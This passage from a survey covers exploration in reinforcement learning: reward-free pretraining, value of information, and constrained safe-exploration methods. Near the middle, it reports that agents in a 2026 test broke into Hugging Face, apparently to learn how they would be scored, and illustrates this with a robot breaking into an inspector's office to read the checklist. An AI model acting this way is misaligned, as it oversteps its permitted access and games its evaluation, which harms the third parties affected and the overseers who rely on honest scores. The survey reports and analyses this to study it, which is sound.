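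Lambert and colleagues built an explorer that plans more directly. Before most moves, it samples many action sequences, uses its model to predict where each would lead, and scores the predicted states for novelty. It takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. This procedure needs an intrinsic reward that can score predicted states, as RND and disagreement can. ICM's reward is the error in predicting the next state, so the agent can't compute it until it has seen that state.

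With the largest datasets, data collected by this planner using RND gave the best average results of any explorer. On the walking task, however, it led to a score of 97, below the 147 from random actions. Lambert and colleagues suggest transferring the learned model, so that the planner could score imagined states by a task reward instead of novelty, but they did not test this.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) does transfer the model, on the camera version of the benchmark that Laskin and colleagues introduced. The agent trains a world model, an actor and a critic during the reward-free phase. For each task, it starts with a copy of the pretrained model, chooses actions with a planner called Dyna-MPC, and keeps updating the model with new data. Keeping the pretrained actor is optional, which makes sense because the robot's physics are the same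 under every reward, but an actor trained for two million steps to seek novelty may be a poor starting point for a task.

Unlike records, a model can be wrong about places where the agent collected little data, and a planner that searches for high reward tends to find the errors that overestimate it. Small errors also add up, so a model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time gets a whole sequence of 50 steps right only about 60% of the time. Planners therefore look only a short way ahead and use a critic to estimate the reward beyond that point. A critic from the exploration phase estimates novelty, so the agent has to train a new one for each task, although it can do much of this on experience simulated by the model.

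### A vector for each reward

Relabelling and planning both take a good deal of computation whenever the reward changes. Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, move nearly all of that computation into the exploration phase.

In the earlier example of a robot choosing one of four doors, the robot spends shares (0, 0.7, 0.3) of its time in rooms A, B and C if it picks door 4. These shares don't depend on the task's rewards, which are (0, 0.5, 1) for the three rooms. Once the robot knows the shares for every door, it can calculate each door's value for any task by multiplying each room's share by its reward and adding the results.

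A camera robot has far too many states for such lists, so it learns two networks that produce short vectors instead. The backward network B turns a state s′ into a vector. The forward network F takes a state s, an action a and a vector z that represents the policy the agent will follow afterwards. Training adjusts both networks until the product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) approximates how often the agent will visit s′ after taking a in s, relative to how often s′ occurs in the records, with later visits counting for less. The visits that follow a step consist of the next state and the visits after it, so the networks can learn from the records without any reward, by making their predictions for successive steps agree.

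When the owner supplies a reward function R, the agent computes one vector from its records:

z_R = the average of B(s′) × R(s′).

In every state, the agent then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_R) · z_R, which estimates the action's value. An action's value is the sum, over all states s′, of how often the agent will visit s′ times the reward there. If F · B is used in place of the visit frequencies, F can be taken out of the sum because it doesn't depend on s′, and the remaining sum is z_R. The agent learns nothing new at this point and only computes an average, which it can estimate from a sample of the records.

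However, short vectors lose information. Suppose the function B gives rooms B and C the same vector, and the records cover the two rooms equally. A reward for being in room B and a reward for being in room C then produce the same z_R, so the robot picks the same door for both. Door 2 is best for room B and door 3 for room C, so the robot does badly on at least one of the tasks.

Another question is which policies the agent should practise before it has a reward. The original method draws z at random from a normal distribution. In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) tested how well this prepares an agent for a limited kind of unknown task, where the reward is a weighted sum of several objectives and the agent learns the weights only at the end. For example, a robot's owner may care about speed and energy use, but the weight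 on each may change from day to day.

The original method did poorly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the random vectors, which look quite unlike those that weighted sums produce. With two objectives, every possible z_R lies on a plane inside a space of many more dimensions, so a random z almost never comes near it. Practising only on that plane didn't work well either, because the agent could settle on poor vectors while the networks were still inaccurate. Chen and colleagues instead draw random weights and compute z from a small random batch of records, which gives noisy averages that spread the practice around the plane. They also train the forward network on the rewards the agent observes.

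After three million steps on six simulated robot tasks with two to five objectives, this version did best or close to best on all six, compared with about ten specialised methods. It beat the original forward-backward method for nearly every set of weights. Unlike the original, it also did well on new objectives, such as jump height, which Chen and colleagues added without retraining after they had trained it on a hopping robot with two objectives.

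This agent is no longer strictly reward-free, because it observes the separate objectives while it explores, though not their weights. The improvement therefore came from giving the agent rough information about what sort of task to expect, which resembles the theoretical saving from a known list of tasks. Chen and colleagues name exploration as the method's main limitation, especially where rewards are sparse, because the vectors can't describe places that the records don't cover.

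### A policy that has learned to explore

So far the agent has stayed in the environment it explored, and only the task has changed. If the agent moves to a new building, its records and models of the old one may be of little use, but it could still benefit from having learned how to search an unfamiliar place efficiently.

Pappalardo's ULEE method trains an agent for this in grid worlds of 13 by 13 squares, of which the agent sees only a 5 by 5 patch. Each world contains objects, rules for what happens when they meet, and a goal that nobody describes to the agent, so it has to find out what earns a reward by trying things.

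The agent's network remembers everything that happened, including the rewards, across a series of episodes in the same world, and uses that history to choose its actions. It is trained on the total reward over the whole series, so it does well if it uses early episodes to search and later ones to repeat what worked. In a new world, its weights stay fixed and it adapts only through its memory.

The pretraining worlds have no rewards, so the agent needs goals to practise on. Another policy first searches each world for states that would make hard goals. ULEE measures a goal's difficulty as one minus the agent's success rate over its last few episodes in the series. If the agent reaches a goal in six of the last ten episodes, the difficulty is 0.4. A network learns to predict difficulty, because measuring it directly would take a whole series of episodes for each candidate. ULEE then picks goals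 at random from those with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9.

Most earlier methods judged a goal's difficulty by the agent's first attempt. ULEE ignores the early episodes because an agent that fails at first but succeeds after five tries already knows how to learn that goal. In Pappalardo's tests, this choice mattered more as the environments became harder.

The tests used worlds with goals and rules not seen in pretraining. Within 20 episodes, ULEE reached more than twice as many goals as a random agent or one pretrained with DIAYN. Over 30 episodes, its average reward rose to as much as three times its starting level. ULEE also kept improving with up to five billion steps of pretraining, while DIAYN stalled or declined. That is 2,500 times the number of exploration steps that Laskin and colleagues allowed, so the method depends on very fast simulation.

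In two of the three sets of worlds, ULEE earned no reward on 60% of tasks. Pappalardo also trained agents with rewards on a fixed set of 2,048 tasks for up to a billion further steps. ULEE remained the best starting point, but no method solved as many as 80% of the tasks in the harder sets.

ULEE also favors some future tasks over others, because its designer has to define what counts as a goal. In the main version, a goal is a certain tally of the objects in the world. In an alternative version, it is an exact arrangement of the grid together with the agent's position. Pappalardo tried both on a set of classic puzzles with different room layouts. On a task about unlocking a door, the tally version scored 0.75 and the alternative 0.02. In a large empty room, where the agent only has to find its way, the tally version scored 0.23 and the alternative 0.53, while DIAYN with the same position-based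 goals scored 0.73. The empty-room scores varied widely between training runs, so only the difference on the unlocking task is clear. That difference fits the idea that practice at changing objects helps with tasks about objects.

Agents built on language models can reuse files, such as the indices and scripts that the system of Samuel, Ursekar and S. prepared for a second model. That second model never changed, so its gains came from the files alone, whereas after fine-tuning a better score may come from the old weights or from the new training. An index helps with almost any question about the documents it covers, but a script helps only with tasks that need its particular operation. The usefulness of scripts written during extra study time therefore depends on what the system's owner later asks, which may be one reason more study did not reliably help.

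## Information seeking tied to a known task

Preparation an agent does before it has a task may turn out to be useless. An agent that knows its task can work out beforehand whether a piece of information could help, and ignore information that couldn't. This task-tied information seeking relies on the value of information, which is the expected gain in task reward from learning something before deciding. Ronald Howard introduced the idea into decision theory in 1966.

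### What a look is worth

A robot has to deliver a parcel by one of two routes. Route A gives a reward of 10. Route B gives 14 if a shortcut is open and 4 if it is closed, which are equally likely. Without looking, the robot expects 9 from B, so it takes A for 10. If it can look at the shortcut first, it takes B when the shortcut is open and A when it is closed, and expects 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12. Looking therefore raises the expected reward by 2, so the robot should give up at most 2 in reward to do it. Afterwards it knows the reward for both routes, and nothing else it could learn would improve the delivery. It has reached satiation, the point at which an agent has no further incentive to gather information.

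Elsewhere in the building, an object is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Finding out which one would give the robot one bit of information, the same amount it got from looking at the shortcut. This bit is worth 0 for the delivery because the robot would take the same route either way. Howard's example was that if losing a fortune on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information.

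Now the owner changes the task and offers 10 points for naming the door that hides the object. A guess earns 5 on average and the right answer earns 10, so the bit that the robot never collected is now worth 5. The robot loses only the effort of the trip if it can still go and check, but the full 5 if it has to answer at once. An agent that earned an intrinsic reward for every bit would have had a reason to check the doors during the delivery, but also to inspect everything else in the building.

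Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, a paper that first appeared in 1999, build this calculation into a learning agent. The agent gives a probability to each possible version of its environment. Each version implies a value for each action, so the agent has a whole range of possible values for an action where most learners keep a single estimate. Learning an action's true value can then raise future reward in only two ways:

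- An action that looked inferior turns out to be better than the current favourite. The gain is its true value minus the favourite's expected value.
- The favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The gain is the runner-up's expected value minus the favourite's true value.

In every other case the agent's choice stays the same and the gain is 0. The value of perfect information (VPI) is the average gain over the agent's beliefs. For route B it is 0.5 × (14 − 10) = 2, as before. If instead route A gave a reward of 12 or 8 with equal chance and B gave a certain 9, the VPI for A would be 0.5 × (9 − 8) = 0.5.

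The agent takes the action with the highest sum of expected value and VPI. Suppose the robot can only learn about the shortcut by trying it. Route B scores 9 + 2 = 11 and route A scores 10 + 0 = 10, so the robot tries B, giving up 1 in expected reward for information worth 2. The rule assumes that the agent will use what it learns, so trying B would be a mistake if the robot had only one parcel to deliver. With two parcels, trying B first earns 21 on average, compared with 20 for taking A twice. With ten parcels, it earns 117 compared with 100.

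### When the agent stops looking

As the agent becomes confident in its estimates, the VPI of every action falls towards 0, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected value. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) saw this in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, where they tested neural agents on a choice between three actions and on an environment with 210 states. The agents' estimates gradually approached the true values, and once an agent was fairly sure which action was best, it made little effort to learn more about the others.

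An agent can also stop gathering information too early. VPI measures the gain from learning one thing and then deciding, and the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning (2016)* describes this failure to look further ahead as the method's main limitation. Suppose the robot's camera reads the shortcut correctly 80% of the time. The first reading is worth 1, half as much as a perfect look. If it comes out "closed", a second reading seems worthless, because even an "open" result would only return the chances to even, and the robot would still take route A. But two more readings would both come out "open" 16% of the time, which would raise B's expected payoff to 12 and gain the robot 2. The two readings together are worth 0.32, yet a robot that considers one reading at a time would stop after the first.

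An agent that plans further ahead has the opposite problem if readings carry no penalty. It always has some reason to keep the camera running, because a long enough run of "closed" readings would change its mind, however sure it is that the shortcut is open. Once "open" readings outnumber "closed" ones by five, the robot gives the shortcut a 99.9% chance of being open, and complete certainty would add only 0.006 to its expected reward. A penalty of 0.01 per reading would then make it stop.

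Looking only one step ahead works worst when the agent must travel to get information. Lu and colleagues study a corridor much like the twenty-move one. The agent knows everything about it except whether the reward at the last position is 0 or 1, so it has one bit to learn. At each earlier position, it can leave the corridor for a known reward below 1. If the best exit gives 0.6 and the two possible end rewards are equally likely, going to the end once loses 0.1 on average but adds an average of 0.2 to every later episode. The first twenty moves teach the agent nothing, so an agent that looks one step ahead has no reason to make them.

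Lu and colleagues' remedy, information-directed sampling, measures how much each action's long-run value would reveal about the best policy. The agent then chooses the action, or a random mix of two actions, with the lowest ratio of squared expected loss to information gained. In this corridor, they prove that the total reward lost over T steps is at most ½√(τT/2), where τ is the length of an episode. For 1,000 episodes of 21 steps, that is about 235 out of a possible 1,000. An agent that chose by coin flip would probably never reach the end. The proof covers only this simple kind of environment, and they say that a general analysis needs more research.

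### Counting what a task needs in bits

The corridor has one unknown bit, but most environments have far more. Lu and colleagues measure the total by the environment's entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify it among all the versions the designer considers possible. An agent that will play one of 1,024 known arcade games needs at most ten bits to identify the game. For a robot that might have to work in any physical setting, the number is very large or infinite. Lu and colleagues describe a "curse of curiosity," in which an agent that tries to collect all these bits may spend its whole life on irrelevant ones.

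They propose instead giving the agent a learning target, something that contains few bits about the environment but is enough for the agent to act well. One of their examples is a slot machine with 5,000 arms, each with its own average payout between 0 and 1. The table shows how many bits different targets require. The first row assumes that the agent needs each average payout only to the nearest 0.01, since learning them exactly would take infinitely many bits.

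| What the agent sets out to learn | Bits |
|---|---|
| The average payout of every arm | about 33,000 |
| Which arm is best | 12.3 |
| The first arm within 0.05 of the best | at most 5.8 |

Lu and colleagues simulated 1,000 pulls, too few to try every arm even once. As they relaxed the target from the best arm to one nearly as good, the agent at first lost much less reward. When they relaxed it further, the losses grew again because the agent settled for poor arms.

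Their general bound on lost reward has the same two parts. The first is the reward lost by settling for the target instead of the best arm, such as 0.05 per pull. The second grows with the square root of the number of bits in the target, so halving the bits reduces it by about 30%. A looser target doesn't always contain fewer bits, however. If one arm pays 1 and all the others pay 0, only the best arm is good enough, and the agent can do no better than try them all.

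The time an agent needs also depends on how much information each action provides. Suppose exactly one of 128 arms gives a reward, so the agent has seven bits to learn. Pulling a single arm yields only about 0.07 bits at first, because that arm will almost certainly give no reward. Lu and colleagues add actions that test a group of arms at once. Testing half of the remaining arms yields a full bit, so seven tests are enough. Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, never uses these tests, because their reward is at most half that of the right arm. Information-directed sampling does use them, and in the simulations the time it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of arms. An agent with a known task may therefore take actions that are not worth taking for their immediate reward if the information helps it get more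 reward later.

### Choosing how much to learn

So far the designer has had to choose the target. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the agent choose it, and revise it as the agent learns more. The agent looks for the target with the lowest value of

bits needed + β × average squared shortfall in reward,

where the designer sets β. With a small β, the agent prefers a target that takes few bits to learn, even if it earns less reward. With a large β, it prefers a target with little shortfall, even if that takes more bits.

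In the delivery example, if the target is always to take the better route, the robot needs one bit and has no shortfall, for a total of 1. If the target is always to take route A, it needs no bits but falls short by 4 half the time, so the average squared shortfall is 8 and the total is 8β. With β = 1/8 the two totals are equal, and the best target lies in between. The robot then takes route B 69% of the time when the shortcut is open and 2% of the time when it is closed. It earns 11.3 on average, which gives it about two-thirds of the benefit of looking, and it needs 0.41 bits, for a total of 0.78.

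This trade-off comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn (2021)* applies the theory to learning targets in general. The designer sets a limit on the acceptable loss, and the theory gives the smallest number of bits a target needs to stay within that limit.

Arumugam and Van Roy tested their agent on simulated slot machines, including one with 250 arms. With β near 0 it pulled arms almost at random, and with a very large β it behaved like Thompson sampling. With some values in between, it found the best arm sooner than Thompson sampling did. Their analysis assumes that an action affects only the next observation and reward, so it doesn't yet cover problems like a robot having to cross a building to learn something.

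Any target that saves bits for one task may leave out information that another task needs. If the owner of the 5,000-armed machine decides to replace the arm that pays least, an agent that has learned only which arm is good enough can give almost no help in finding it, while an agent that has learned all 33,000 bits can identify it immediately. As a compromise, Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent could seek information that improves several predictions about its future, beyond the reward for its current task. They expect this to help when the agent has to handle many tasks.

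### Why a task-tied agent looks safer

Many people who worry about what an agent might do while it learns prefer one that seeks only the information its task requires. An auditor can check each observation such an agent makes by asking which decision it could have changed. If it couldn't have changed any, something has gone wrong. This check doesn't work for an agent rewarded for information itself, because that agent has a reason to observe anything it doesn't yet know about.

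A task-tied agent's exploration is also easier to predict. A designer can use the agent's beliefs and reward function to estimate what it will investigate and the most reward it will give up to do so, such as 2 for the shortcut. If looking lowers its reward and the environment stays the same, the agent eventually stops exploring on its own, whereas an explorer without a task needs a separate stopping rule.

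An agent tied to a known task also goes to fewer places. With the workshop task, the robot in the four rooms never has to open the right-hand door, while the explorer of Jin and colleagues tries every action in every room it can reach. Lu and colleagues consider a case in which most situations carry large penalties in every version of the environment that the agent thinks possible. A task-tied agent avoids these situations because it already knows they carry penalties, while an agent that wants a complete model would accept the penalties to learn how the situations work.

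These advantages follow from the definitions. The experiments of Lu and colleagues and of Arumugam and Van Roy measured how efficiently agents learned, but not how safely.

### Broad tasks, wrong beliefs and overreach

A narrow task limits exploration more than a broad one. Suppose the owner will ask about one of 100 pairs of doors, chosen at random, and give the robot 10 points for the right answer. Each pair hides one bit, and each bit is now worth 0.05 points, a hundredth of its value when the owner was certain to ask about it. If the robot loses 0.01 points per look, it will check all 100 pairs, just as an agent without a task might. A general-purpose assistant that may have to answer almost any question is in much the same position, because knowing its task rules out very little.

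The limit also depends on the agent's beliefs, because the agent uses them to calculate the value of information. Suppose the shortcut is open half the time, but the robot believes it is open only 1% of the time. The robot then values a look at 0.04, when the true value is 2. If looking reduces its reward by 0.1, this mistaken belief leads it to take route A every day and never see the evidence that would correct it. If the shortcut instead opens or closes at random every night, a look is worth 2 again every morning, and the robot never stops looking.

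Even an agent with sound beliefs may miscalculate the value of perfect information (VPI). In one of Dearden and colleagues' methods, the agent estimates VPI by sampling possible environments from its beliefs, solving each as if it were real, and averaging the gains. Suppose the agent believes route B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a reward of 1,000 and otherwise gives 4. Learning which is true is worth 0.99. But there is a 90% chance that none of 100 sampled environments has the large reward, in which case the agent estimates the value as 0. The method also requires a list of possible states, actions and rewards before learning starts, so the agent can't value investigating anything that isn't on the list. Neural agents only approximate such beliefs, for example with an ensemble of ten or twenty networks, so an auditor who repeats the agent's calculation will get the same errors.

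A known task can also lead an agent to overstep when seeking information. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

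For an agent trying to get a high score, information about the scoring is among the most valuable. Suppose a robot earns 10 points if its work passes an inspection. It passes 60% of the time when it has to guess the criteria and 95% of the time when it knows them, so reading the inspector's checklist raises its expected score by 3.5 points. The gain is the same if the robot has to break into the inspector's office to read the checklist. The task determines which information is useful to the robot, but not which ways of getting it are acceptable. Unless the reward function also penalizes breaking in, the robot loses only the time it takes.

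## Harm done while exploring, and constraints that limit it

A robot exploring without a task will enter a forbidden office even if no checklist leads it there, because it has to collect data from every place it can reach, including dangerous ones.

### Hazards count as states to visit

Suppose the cellar in the four-room building is flooded, and the water ruins any robot that enters. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues ignores a state only if every policy reaches it with probability below a small threshold. Going right twice reaches the cellar 72% of the time, so the cellar becomes one of the robot's practice targets, and the robot has to try both actions in the water.

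The coverage guarantee sets a minimum number of accidents. Each of the two actions in the cellar must appear in at least 0.72/48, or 1.5%, of the recorded episodes. If the robot records 7,200 episodes, it will ruin itself at least about 216 times, not counting the practice. Outside the theory, the owner would lose a robot in each of these accidents.

The algorithm is working as intended here, because the owner might later put a reward in the cellar and the robot could plan for it only with data from the cellar. Greater accuracy requires the robot to investigate more hazards, because the threshold shrinks in proportion to ε. At ε = 0.001, the robot must also investigate a hazard that its best attempt reaches once in 72,000 episodes.

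A robot tied to the workshop task stays out of the water, but one tied to the cellar task goes in as often as it can, unless the reward function also penalises the damage. A task-tied agent therefore enters a hazard only when doing so helps with its task, which doesn't make it safe in general.

Neural explorers have the same problem. A fall is hard to predict and leaves a robot in a position it has rarely recorded, so rewards for prediction error and for reaching states with little data both encourage falling until it becomes familiar. Laskin and colleagues warned that because pretraining involves no task reward, "the resulting agents may develop policies that are not aligned with human intent." They expected the danger to grow as robots became more capable of harming themselves or their surroundings, and called for ways to keep exploration within broad human preferences. Reward-free skill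 learners find forbidden behaviour so easily that *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses one to generate examples of constraint violations for training safer agents.

### Exploring within a known limit

Most methods for limiting harm give the agent a cost for harmful states or actions, in addition to its reward. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode stays below a limit τ. This model is called a constrained Markov decision process. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) argues for keeping cost separate from reward so that the agent can't offset harm with high reward, and so that the two can have different requirements during learning, when poor performance is tolerable but every episode must be safe.

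*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) applies this to the two-phase protocol. Its agent, SWEET, explores without a reward but must satisfy the limit in every episode. SWEET must be given the cost of every action in every state, the limit τ, and a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by at least a known margin κ. The lowest cost any policy can achieve must also be strictly below τ.

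An agent with no prior information can't guarantee safety, because it doesn't yet know which actions lead to harm. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes how a cautious agent assumes the worst when planning with anything it hasn't tried, so early on, every policy may look too dangerous to run. Huang and colleagues argue that engineers often already have a usable baseline, such as a rule-based driving program or the settings experts use to run a mobile phone network.

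In the flooded building, let entering the cellar cost 1 and set τ to 0.2. The baseline is to go left in every episode, which costs 0 and leaves a margin of nearly 0.2. SWEET then works as follows:

1. It estimates the transitions from its records and computes, for each policy, an upper bound U on how far the estimated total reward or cost could be from the truth.
2. While the baseline's estimated cost plus its U is above about 0.1, the records are too thin to trust, and the agent keeps running the baseline.
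3. After that, it may run any policy whose estimated cost plus U is at most 0.2. It picks the one with the largest U, because that policy will teach it the most.
4. It stops when even the largest U among the permitted policies is small.

The robot still visits the cellar under these rules, but less often. If it goes right twice in a quarter of its episodes and left in the rest, it gets flooded 18% of the time, so SWEET permits this policy once U has fallen to 0.02.

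This mixing also lets the agent learn enough about policies it may never run. A mixture's U is at least the weighted average of the U of its parts. If the mixture above has a U of 0.01, the forbidden policy of always going right can't have a U above 0.04, since it makes up a quarter of the mixture. The agent sets its stopping threshold low enough to cover the forbidden policies. With high probability, every policy it ran was within the limit, and afterwards it can plan a near-optimal policy for any reward. It can also respect a different cost limit that the owner introduces after exploration, provided that limit leaves some room as well.

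How much extra data this takes depends on how tight the limit is. With total reward scaled to at most 1, the bound without a constraint is about HS²A/ε² episodes. With one, it is

(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

where Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost. The "nearly no additional" in the title treats Δ and κ as constants. For the robot, Δ is 0.2 and the factor 1/Δ² is 25. If the owner accepts only one flooding in a thousand episodes, the factor is a million. These are upper bounds, and a better analysis might lower them, but a tight limit plainly leaves the robot few chances to gather data on the far side of it.

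The theory does not cover a limit of zero, because no baseline can have a cost strictly below zero. The "zero constraint violation" that Huang and colleagues prove means that each policy's *expected* cost stays within τ. At τ = 0.2, a robot could therefore ruin itself in nearly one episode in five without violating the constraint.

An agent with a known task also needs more episodes when the limit is tight. Liu and Li (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that SAH³/ε² episodes are enough if the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, the same order as with no limit. If the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, their bound is SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ measures how much room the limit leaves. In the example with 100 states, this stricter requirement raises the bound from 25 million episodes to 2.5 billion when ζ = 1.

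In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent explores before it knows how its owner will weigh several objectives. During an initial estimation phase, its policies may exceed the limits by a bounded amount. After that phase, with high probability, every policy it runs while exploring is safe. The bound on this phase's length contains the term H⁴S²A, which is a billion in the same example, so the unsafe period could be very long.

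For continuous systems such as robot joints, *ActSafe* (2024) uses an agent's uncertainty about its learned model as the intrinsic reward and restricts exploration to behavior it can show to be safe. The guarantees assume that the dynamics are smooth. A version for high-dimensional problems applies the same ideas heuristically and outperformed competing methods on most of the tasks tested.

### Learning the limit by crossing it

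An agent that has no safe baseline can learn where the limit lies from its own accidents. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, train a neural agent to spread its visits over the states as evenly as possible while its expected cost per episode stays within a budget d. CEM stands for constrained entropy maximisation. The agent estimates entropy from the distances between its records, as APT does, and it maximises

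entropy − ω × (expected cost − d).

The weight ω determines how strongly the agent is penalized for harm. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm raises ω in proportion to how far the average cost exceeded the budget, or lowers it, though never below zero, if the average cost fell below the budget. With a step size of 0.01, a budget of 25 and an average cost of 45, ω rises by 0.2. The agent then gives up some evenness to reduce cost, and the process settles when the two balance.

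Yang and Spaan show that the weight ends up near its best value even if each policy update is imperfect, provided that the problem has a certain curvature, which may require an extra term in the objective. Their result does not limit the harm done during training.

The experiments tested CEM in five simulated environments, with ten training runs each. In one, a point had to avoid a hazard in the middle of a room, and in the hardest, a car moved among fixed hazards and moving obstacles. MEPOL, which maximises entropy with no constraint, explored very widely in every environment but exceeded the cost budget. Maps of its visits in the three simpler environments show that it covered the unsafe areas too. Two cautious methods stayed within budget but left much of the safe area unvisited. Only CEM ended up within budget while also exploring widely.

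Yang and Spaan then used three of these explorers as guides for agents learning a new task in two of the environments. With MEPOL as the guide, the new agent quickly earned high rewards but had about as many accidents as an agent that learned from scratch. With a very cautious guide, it had almost no accidents but learned less than an agent with no guide. With CEM's explorer as the guide, it earned good rewards and trained safely. The comparison slightly favours CEM, because the researchers switched off a rescue mechanism when MEPOL was the guide, reasoning that an unsafe explorer could not perform rescues.

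### A guide trained where accidents are allowed

The rescue mechanism comes from *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), which trains two agents. The first, the guide, explores a laboratory or simulator where accidents don't matter. It observes costs but no task reward, and it gets an intrinsic reward for moving far at each step and for varying its actions. Once the task is known, the second agent, the student, learns it with the guide's help in the real environment, where accidents do matter.

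The student receives a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would probably have chosen, and this bonus shrinks as the student becomes safer. In the version that worked best, the student also acts alone in each episode until it first incurs a safety cost, and the guide then controls the rest of the episode.

Any policy that is safe in training, including the guide's, is provably safe in the real environment under three assumptions. Both environments must offer the same actions. The cost limit in the real environment must be at least as high as in training. The training environment must preserve everything that affects cost, so that two real situations the guide can't tell apart always have the same expected future cost. It may leave out the rest, such as where the student's goal will be.

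In three simulated navigation environments with ten runs each, only two methods stayed within the cost limit throughout the student's training. One used the guide with the rescue rule, and the other used an expert already trained on the target task. Agents that learned from scratch broke the limit early, and in the hardest environment they never became safe. Starting the student from pretrained weights instead of using a guide did not make it safe, and sometimes made it worse.

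The results don't count the guide's accidents, which happened where they were allowed, or the data used to train it. Yang and colleagues reason that one guide can serve many tasks, so the data it needed becomes negligible as tasks accumulate. Their "real" environment was a simulation that ran on the same software as the laboratory, so the experiments don't test the move to a physical robot. The rescue rule also starts only after the first cost. That is acceptable if a few bumps into a vase per episode are tolerable, but too late for a robot that is already under water.

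### Steering by what people prefer

The methods so far assume that someone can write down a cost. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, object that a limit defined in advance reflects only what its author thought of, so it can't adapt when the agent discovers a new way to cause harm. Their agent, HaSD, learns from a person who watches pairs of short recordings and says which is better. A network learns a reward that explains these choices, and the agent maximises

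α × (learned human reward) + (skill-discovery reward),

where the second term has the same form as METRA's reward for travelling in a chosen direction. A larger α gives more acceptable skills and fewer different ones. HaSD can also learn skills for a range of α at once, so that a user picks the balance afterwards.

The main test took place in a circular room with four hazardous areas. After learning its skills, each agent had to combine them to reach random goals, with no information about hazards at that stage. The table gives averages over nine training runs, with 1,000 goals. LSD is a forerunner of METRA and the basis of HaSD.

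| Method | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, no human input | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| DIAYN, no human input | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| HaSD, skill discovery and preferences together | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then variety | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD reached one fewer goal in a hundred and reduced the cost from hazards by 44%, so what it had learned about the hazards carried over to a task that did not specify them. It still did not avoid them entirely. The approach that satisfied the preferences first was the safest, but its skills covered too little of the room to reach many goals.

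These preferences came from a program that always judged correctly. When the researchers gave 1,400 comparisons themselves, which took about an hour, the results were similar but noisier. With only 40 comparisons, HaSD was no better aligned than LSD. HaSD also needs a careful choice of α, since a negative value would make it seek out what people dislike. On three more complicated simulated robots, the skill-discovery reward produced little movement, so plain LSD did little harm there.

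*Do's and Don'ts*, a paper from 2024, replaces the comparisons with videos. Its method, DoDont, trains a network on recordings of wanted and unwanted behaviour and uses the network to steer skill discovery. The videos are easier to collect because they need no action or reward labels, but someone still has to choose which behaviour counts as unwanted.

### Hazards that nobody named

All these methods depend on a signal of what counts as harm, which may be a cost function, a person's choices or a set of videos. This signal provides partial knowledge of what people want, so the agent already knows one thing that every future task will have in common.

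A cost signal does not limit exploration of hazards it leaves out. Suppose the owner assigns a cost to the flooded cellar but forgets that the storeroom has a gas valve at robot height. Storeroom visits then have a cost of 0, so SWEET does not limit them as it looks for the permitted policy it is most uncertain about. Keeping the robot out of the cellar most of the time may even send it to the storeroom more often. A robot that knows it only has to reach the workshop has no reason to enter the storeroom, so it leaves the valve alone without being warned. It would also be in danger if the quickest route to the workshop led past the valve.

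Human feedback can mark turning the gas valve as harmful, but only after the robot has turned it and someone has compared a recording of that with another. HaSD also trains on its skill-discovery reward alone at first, because early behaviour is too limited to be worth comparing. The feedback therefore comes after some of the accidents. That may be good enough for scratched paint, but even the first gas leak must be prevented. A general penalty for side effects, which some researchers base on the tasks an agent could still do afterwards, is meant to avoid the need for a list of things the robot must not do.

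### How far simulation helps

If the robot explores in a simulator, the 216 floodings use only computing time. Simulation can also help the owner find forgotten hazards. The owner can notice in the records that a simulated explorer keeps turning a valve, and add a cost to every record in which it does so, just as relabelling adds a new reward. An explorer that tries everything will find hazards that a robot following one task would miss.

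The simulator must contain the hazard, however. If the simulated cellar is dry and the real one is flooded, the guide learns that the cellar is harmless and will lead the real robot into the water. Yang and colleagues say that if the costs or the robot's typical paths change between the two environments, what the guide learned may not help with safety. Setting a stricter limit in training gives some protection. A guide held to a cost of 0.05 in the simulator meets a real limit of 0.2 as long as accidents are at most four times as common in the building. But a stricter limit doesn't protect against an accident that can't happen in the simulator. Physics software can simulate a vase falling off a table, but it won't account for the papers underneath being the only copies unless someone adds that information.

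Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, train without a simulator because simulation requires an accurate model and reliable transfer to the physical robot. Their system, URSA, taught a real four-legged robot a range of gaits from five hours of its own movement. The researchers defined safe states by hand, mainly as those in which the robot is upright. A critic network predicts how unsafe each skill will be, and when it predicts unsafe behavior, the training objective shifts weight from performance to safety. The robot draws its skills from a collection of 4,096 that never includes features of unsafe states.

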